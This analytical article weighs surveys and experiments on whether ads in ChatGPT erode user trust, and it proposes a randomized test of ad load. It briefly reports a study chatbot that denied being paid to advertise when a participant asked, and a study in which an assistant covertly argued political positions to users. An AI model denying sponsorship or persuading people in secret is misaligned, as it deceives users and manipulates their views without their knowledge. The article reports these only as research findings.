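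More than a third of the survey responses about concerns mentioned trust and objectivity, especially hidden ads that might sway people without their knowledge. About a fifth of participants worried that a model writing ads would make false claims about the product, and an eighth wanted ads to be relevant and unobtrusive. OpenAI partly addresses the first two worries by labeling ads and having advertisers supply them. The survey is therefore better evidence against ads written into answers than against ads in a box below them.

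Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports a larger poll from just before the launch, in which 63% of Americans said ads would make them trust AI search results less and 36% said ads would simplify their shopping. Ipsos surveyed 1,085 adults on 27 and 28 January 2026, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, according to EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026). The poll is good evidence of opinion at the time, but respondents were predicting their reaction to something they hadn't seen, and only a little over half had used AI search. Ipsos also described OpenAI as putting paid placements in ChatGPT's responses, which OpenAI had promised not to do, and some respondents may have pictured the same thing.

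Another January survey, by Mod7 Research Strategy, found that 46% of American users of AI assistants resisted both AI ads and AI agents that shop for them. EMARKETER's headline, *Most genAI users reject AI ads and shopping agents alike*, overstates this result, since 46% is not a majority.

People's answers were much milder when pollsters asked what they would do. Forrester polled 409 users of AI chatbots and search tools in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada from 6 to 9 February, as ads were starting. 83% said they would keep using free versions despite ads, and only 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. Forrester drew the sample from its own online panel and didn't weight it to match the population, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. Still, 83% is high enough that a somewhat different sample would probably also have shown a majority.

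Surveys conducted after the launch add limited evidence. In May, the research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 American users of AI assistants. The title of its report, *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, roughly summarizes its conclusion. Zappi sells consumer research to advertisers, and it cautioned that the survey measured stated attitudes among early adopters, not future behavior.

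The marketing agency Fractl surveyed 1,008 American consumers for Chain Store Age's *Despite trust issues, consumer use of AI search grows*. The share who found AI more helpful than traditional search fell from 82% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, and the share who found it less helpful rose from 3% to 17%. Yet 70% said they had used AI more for product and brand searches over the past year.

Fractl's results don't show that ads caused the fall, because it asked about AI search in general, including tools without ads. People may also have become better at spotting mistakes, or Google's AI answers may have lowered their opinion of AI search as a whole. A 28-point fall in one year is large enough that the two samples may also have differed.

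### When people don't notice the ads

For an experiment in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and advertised products by recommending them in its replies. They told 179 Americans that the study was about the chatbot's personality and had them use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter.

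About a third of the participants got no ads, a third got unlabeled ads, and a third got ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

About half of the participants who were shown labeled ads didn't notice the label, and only four clicked it. Many participants noticed products and brands but didn't recognize them as advertising. Some mistook the links for sources, which made the chatbot seem more credible.

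GPT-4o users who got unlabeled ads rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than those who got no ads. Labeling the ads lowered these ratings, but they were still higher than those from users without ads. Opinions became sharply negative only once the questionnaire asked about advertising. Participants then called the ads manipulative and intrusive, and some felt tricked. One had asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it had answered no.

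If OpenAI's trust metric resembles the first questionnaire, it could stay flat or even rise while people fail to notice the ads. The later answers have the opposite problem, because asking people whether a chatbot manipulated them suggests that it might have. Each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 people, so small differences between groups could be due to chance.

The results don't directly apply to ChatGPT, which keeps its ads in a separate box, where they are easier to recognize than in a sentence of a meal plan. Tang and colleagues also put an ad in every reply where one was even remotely relevant, an average of nearly eight per conversation. Each session lasted about half an hour, so the experiment can't show how people feel after six months of occasional ads.

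*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ad's position matters. For each of 258 conversations, it kept the answer and the product the same and put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs and answered six questions about each pair, including which felt more trustworthy, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

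Ai and colleagues converted the overall preferences into scores for the four positions that add up to 1, so a position that people neither favor nor avoid scores 0.25. Each score below for the early position is 1 minus the sum of the other three.

| Position of the ad | Labeled as sponsored | Not labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Early in the answer | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Late in the answer | 0.25 | 0.35 |
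| After the answer | 0.36 | 0.28 |

People who had a preference chose a labeled ad after the answer over one before it about two times in three (scores of 0.36 and 0.18). They also said they would be most likely to click a labeled ad if it came after the answer. OpenAI therefore seems to have picked the position that best suits both users and advertisers.

This study can't show whether ads reduce trust, because every version contained an ad. People can prefer an ad at the end to one at the beginning and still prefer having none. Twelve people at universities made all the judgments, an average of 1,548 each, so the study is smaller than the number of judgments suggests.

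### Why people keep using a product whose ads they dislike

ChatGPT's total number of weekly users kept growing after ads arrived, so there was no mass departure. But the total is a poor measure of the ads' effect, because only nine countries had ads until 24 August, and growth elsewhere could have hidden losses in the United States.

Similarweb found that 65.3% of sessions continue after an ad, but that figure alone doesn't show whether ads drive users away. Every session has a last answer, even without ads. If sessions without ads averaged 2.9 answers, users would also send another message after about 65% of those answers. Similarweb would need to show how often people continue after an ad-free answer to a similar question.

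Habit is one reason people may keep using a chatbot whose ads they dislike. By September many consumers had settled into routines with a preferred chatbot, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026). An annoyed user may take months to try another, so a six-week test would end too early to show them leaving.

A lack of alternatives is a less convincing explanation, because Claude and Gemini both have free versions without ads. But only 6.4% of people with the ChatGPT app also have Claude on their phones, according to EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out*. The others would have to install Claude and start without their old chats and memories.

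The annoyance may also be mild. Someone who would pay $10 a month to keep ChatGPT and $2 a month to remove the ads has good reason to stay despite disliking them. Staying shows only that the ads bother people less than losing ChatGPT would. Forrester's 83% fits this explanation well.

Or people may not notice the ads. This was an excellent explanation in March, but it got weaker as the number of ads rose.

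The gap between stated trust and use also existed before ChatGPT had ads, though the ads may have widened it. In September 2025, Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reported that 58% of Americans were using AI for search.

These explanations lead to different predictions for OpenAI. If people are a little annoyed, OpenAI can probably keep the present number of ads indefinitely. If they haven't noticed the ads, showing more will bring out the dislike that surveys found. If they stay out of habit, usage will decline slowly, and more of them will leave when a friend recommends something better.

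People could also keep using ChatGPT but stop asking it for certain kinds of advice. Someone might still use it for homework but go elsewhere for advice on buying a mattress. Total usage would barely change, but OpenAI would lose the conversations that advertisers pay for.

### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether ads reduce trust, OpenAI could randomly assign Free users to see no ads, the current number or twice as many, and keep each user in the same group for six months. All groups should have the same model and message limits. Free users who have switched ads off can't serve as the comparison group, because they chose to do so.

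Companies already run advertising experiments on millions of users. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day experiment on an app search platform with just over 5 million users, each of whom stayed in one group throughout. The comparison group saw one ad per search, and other groups could see more. A test of whether ads reduce trust in ChatGPT would also need a group that saw no ads.

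*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also tracked trust in a working AI assistant, which secretly argued for or against a universal basic income with some of its users. The study collected weekly ratings of the assistant and of people's trust in it, and measured trust again at the end. OpenAI could ask similar questions every week, along with some about the ads. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) used suitable ad questions with a simulated ChatGPT, asking how distracting, forced or invasive an ad felt and whether people would rather pay $20 a month to avoid it.

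A common rule of thumb gives the number of survey answers needed:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest change worth detecting)²

With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a one-point change in trust requires 10,000 people per group. If one user in twenty answers the survey, OpenAI would have to invite 200,000 per group. At the November rate of roughly $17 per person per year, removing ads from 200,000 Americans for six months would cost about $1.7 million, or about seven hours of OpenAI's ad revenue.

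OpenAI should count everyone it assigned to a group, including people who stop using ChatGPT. If ads drive away the angriest users, the remaining respondents will look more trusting. Alongside the survey scores, OpenAI should publish each group's retention, messages, subscriptions and complaints, with margins of error and the exact questions. It should also define "no impact", for example as a change in trust of less than one point after six months.

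Even this experiment would miss any trust lost when people read that ChatGPT has ads, because that could lower every group's scores equally, including those of people who never see an ad. Comparing countries would help. Canada got ads in April and most of Europe in late August, and Morning Consult surveys people about AI brands every day in more than 40 countries. If trust in ChatGPT fell in Canada over those four months but held steady in France and Germany, ads would be a likely cause.
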